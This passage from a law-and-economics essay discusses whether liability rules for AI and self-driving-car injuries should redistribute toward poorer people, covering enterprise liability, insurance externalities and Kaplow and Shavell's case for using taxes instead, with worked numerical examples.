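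If they are right, less of the higher price is wasted. But poorer buyers would still subsidise richer ones if awards for pain rose with income. One psychological reason to expect this is the "thick skin bias" that Sommers and Cheek describe in *Noneconomic Tort Damages and Biased Beliefs About Vulnerability to Harm*, the belief that the same event hurts poorer people less. For example, people think bullying harms a five-year-old from a well-off family more than one from a poor family. Jurors with this bias could award a poor victim less for the same pain. The fixed payments in Logue's no-fault scheme for AI injuries would reduce the bias's effect.

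### When insurers don't price the risk

Hanson and Logue's main argument for enterprise liability is that people's own insurers don't charge them more for using dangerous products, so other policyholders share the cost. They call this the *first-party insurance externality*. Logue later applied the same argument to AI.

In one of their examples, each can of tuna carries an expected injury cost of 10 cents. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries can add 10 cents to the price of each can. A health insurer could add $10 to the premium of someone who plans to eat 100 cans, but she would have a reason to lie about her plans, and the insurer couldn't check. Insurers also have little reason to study the risks of products. If one insurer found that a certain lawnmower was safer and offered a discount to people who owned it, rival insurers could copy the discount without paying for the research.

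The externality affects people who can't afford a risky product as well as those who buy it. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the insurance that most states require drivers to buy covers far less than the cost of a serious injury. Much of the cost of crashes therefore falls on health and disability insurers, who don't adjust their premiums for how people drive.

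Suppose ten people share a health plan. Six of them drive, and each driver adds $500 a year in injury costs to the plan. All ten pay $300 each to cover this, including the four who don't drive. If carmakers paid for the injuries instead, each driver would pay $500 more for a car and $300 less for health insurance. Each non-driver would save $300. Poorer people would gain from the change if they drove less than others and their health premiums actually fell.

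A buyer without health insurance can't pass the cost of an injury to an insurer, so if she understands the risks and can pay for her own injuries, she already has a good reason to choose the safer product. But she may not be able to pay. One of the household robots described earlier was $50 cheaper but carried an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 injury. If bankruptcy would limit an uninsured buyer's loss to $20,000, choosing that robot saves her $50 and the added risk costs her only $20 on average. The hospital may have to absorb the rest of her bill.

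Enterprise liability would also give her cover she doesn't have. Suppose she has $20,000 and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $15,000 hospital bill. With logarithmic utility, she would pay up to $27.71 for full cover. A no-fault scheme that spent 7% of its money on overhead would add $16.13 to the price, leaving her $11.58 better off. If only 52% of the money reached victims, as with car accident lawsuits, the price would rise by $28.85 and she would be slightly worse off. So enterprise liability could help uninsured people a good deal if it were cheap to run, but it might not help them at all if it relied on expensive lawsuits.

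Priest thought few Americans lacked some form of insurance, and Hanson and Logue assumed nearly everyone had it. Their debate therefore provides little information about the people judges had most wanted to protect.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Instead of assigning losses to those best able to absorb them, a lawmaker who wants to help the poor could use taxes and benefits. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that this is nearly always more efficient.

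A legal rule that takes more from rich people has the main drawback of a tax, which is that people work less when they keep less of what they earn. If courts take an extra 1% of rich people's income, the rich have the same reason to work less as if the tax rate had risen from 30% to 31%. The legal rule also distorts the conduct it regulates.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, give the example of yachts that collide with poor fishermen's boats. Suppose a court awards a fisherman $1,500 for $1,000 of damage. A yacht owner would then spend $1,200 to prevent an otherwise certain collision, wasting $200. A tax on the rich could pay the fisherman the extra $500 without encouraging that waste.

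Their 1994 article works through a larger example, in which incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. Under an efficient liability rule, accidents cost everyone $1,000, including damages and the cost of taking care. A rule that favours the poor lowers this cost to $500 for people with no income but raises it to $2,000 for the richest. The average cost rises to $1,250 because the rich take too much care and the poor too little.

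People also pay 20% tax on income above $10,000, and those below that level receive 20% of the shortfall. Kaplow and Shavell show that the government could return to the efficient rule and change the tax so that nobody's total payment changes:

| Income | Tax + accident costs, rule favouring the poor | Tax + accident costs, efficient rule and new tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 + $500 = −$1,500 | −$2,500 + $1,000 = −$1,500 |
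| $33,333 | $4,667 + $1,000 = $5,667 | $4,667 + $1,000 = $5,667 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 + $2,000 = $20,000 | $19,000 + $1,000 = $20,000 |

Under both arrangements, a person who earns another dollar loses 21.5 cents of it, so people work the same amount. But the new tax raises an average of $250 more per person, exactly what the old rule wasted. The government could divide that money equally and make everyone better off.

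Kaplow and Shavell add that legal rules are a clumsy way to help the poor. They affect only people who have accidents, and some plaintiffs are richer than the defendants they sue. Courts could avoid the second problem by basing damages on each person's income, but few people have proposed this. AI systems could make it easier, since a bank's software could deduct more from each fraud refund for richer customers. The deduction would then act as a small extra tax on income.

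The argument is weaker when a harm really is unavoidable, because charging a rich party can't distort the precautions people take. Charging that party may still discourage useful activities.

### Four objections

Chris Sanchirico argued in 2000 that an income tax misses some of the ways people can be badly off. Someone who finds it hard to avoid accidents may have a harder life in general, and lowering the damages she owes would help her. Kaplow and Shavell accept this logic but point out that lower damages would also help rich people who are clumsy. The argument therefore gives no general reason to favour the poor, though it matters more when poverty itself makes it harder to take care, as with a driver who can't afford new brakes.

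Christine Jolls, another American law professor, pointed out in 1998 that people may not respond to a possible lawsuit as they do to a tax. A tax comes out of every pay packet, whereas many people never expect to cause an accident. In the example above, the rule that favours the poor adds 1.5 cents to the cost of earning another dollar. If people don't notice that cost, they work more than they would under the new tax, and the extra work could be worth more than the $250 per person that the rule wastes. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people might just as easily overestimate the cost of a legal rule. Some people may also notice the cost only through higher prices.

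*When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, also lists this failure to notice as one condition that can justify departing from an efficient rule. Tax evasion is another. For example, a rich person may hide income from the tax office but find it harder to hide a yacht.

In Kaplow and Shavell's example, people with no income lose $500 when the liability rule changes and get it back only if the legislature raises their benefits. Weisbach (2024) notes in *Redistribution with Political Constraints* that several scholars doubt taxes and benefits will adjust in this way. Kaplow and Shavell answer that legislators would probably notice if courts redistributed much money, so a legislature that opposes redistribution would probably block it in the courts too. That is plausible for large transfers, but a small rule about who pays for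 blocked payments might attract much less attention.

Calabresi raised a more basic objection in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), as Geistfeld explains. He argued that people will already have made any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, even after counting the cost of arranging it. Unless someone invents a better way of doing things, every remaining change has losers. Economists who recommend a rule must therefore state who will lose and why that is acceptable.

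Kaplow and Shavell's example fits this description. Changing the liability rule alone hurts the poor, and they concede that a few people might lose in practice even if the tax changed too. But a lawmaker can't tell from Calabresi's point whether to help those losers through taxes or liability. He thought it "far from obvious" that taxes and benefits alone were more efficient than a mixture of policies, and the better choice probably depends on the harm. Taxes are likely to be better if a liability rule makes people much less careful. But charging the richer party may be the only practical way to help when the harm is unavoidable and the legislature won't raise benefits.

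### Old cars and pedestrians

The Cato Institute's article proposes that carmakers pay the medical bills, lost wages and property damage from every crash involving their vehicles. The rule would apply only to cars sold after the law took effect, so new cars would become more expensive relative to old ones.

Suppose crashes cost an average of $6,000 over the life of an ordinary new car and $1,500 over the life of a self-driving one, and carmakers add these amounts to their prices. If richer people are the first to buy self-driving cars, as Berkey expects, poorer people who buy ordinary new cars will pay $4,500 more for crashes. This gives them a reason to buy the safer car, but they may not be able to afford it. A family that keeps its fifteen-year-old hatchback avoids the extra charge, but can't claim from the carmaker under the new scheme if the car skids into a tree.

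Pedestrians would get cover without buying a car, but poorer people as a group could still lose money. Suppose low earners buy 20% of new cars and so pay 20% of the cost of compensation, and an injured high earner receives five times as much as an injured low earner. If three quarters of injured pedestrians are low earners, low earners receive 37.5% of the compensation. If only half are, low earners receive 17%, which is less than they pay. Equal payouts would raise their share to 75% in the first case and 50% in the second.

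Poorer people also own machines that hurt others, and they may be unable to pay for the damage. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied a rule under which the manufacturer pays whatever the user can't. Suppose a rich person and a poor person each own a robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100,000 of harm to a stranger. The rich owner could pay all of it, but the poor owner only $10,000. The manufacturer expects to pay $90 for the poor owner's shortfall, so it adds $45 to the price of each robot. Including the damages each owner expects to pay, accidents cost the rich owner $145 and the poor owner $55. The rich buyer subsidises the poor one, and victims receive full compensation. Hay and Spier warn that this rule can distort safety when buyers differ in wealth, so making only the user liable is sometimes more efficient.

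### When the insured drop their cover

Steering losses towards insured people can give them a reason to cancel their insurance. Suppose self-driving cars cause $200,000 of unavoidable damage a year to the parked cars of 1,000 owners. If all the owners are insured, this adds $200 to each premium. If the software starts to hit only insured cars, an owner who cancels her policy avoids both the damage and the premium.

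Some owners will still want insurance against fire and theft. Suppose they fall into five groups of 200, who would pay at most $190, $230, $300, $600 and $1,200 extra to keep it. The extra cost starts at $200 each, so the first group drops its insurance. The remaining 800 owners share the damage and pay an extra $250 each, so the second group leaves. The extra cost rises to $333, and the third group leaves too. The last 400 owners pay an extra $500 each and stay insured.

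The owners who leave first are likely to include many poorer ones, for whom $200 is a lot of money. The software spares their cars, but they lose their protection against fire and theft.

High premiums were already a serious burden for some American drivers before self-driving cars. Cummins and Weiss, in *Regulation and the Automobile Insurance Crisis*, report that car insurance prices rose by 10.8% a year from 1984 to 1989, compared with 3.5% for consumer prices. Some drivers in Philadelphia and Los Angeles paid more than $3,000 a year, and for some people the premium approached the value of the car.

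A government could require everyone to buy insurance, which would keep the extra cost at $200 per owner. But an owner who couldn't afford it would have to sell her car or drive illegally. If the software ignored insurance when it chose what to hit, cancelling a policy would no longer protect a car from damage, and owners would have a reason to stay insured.
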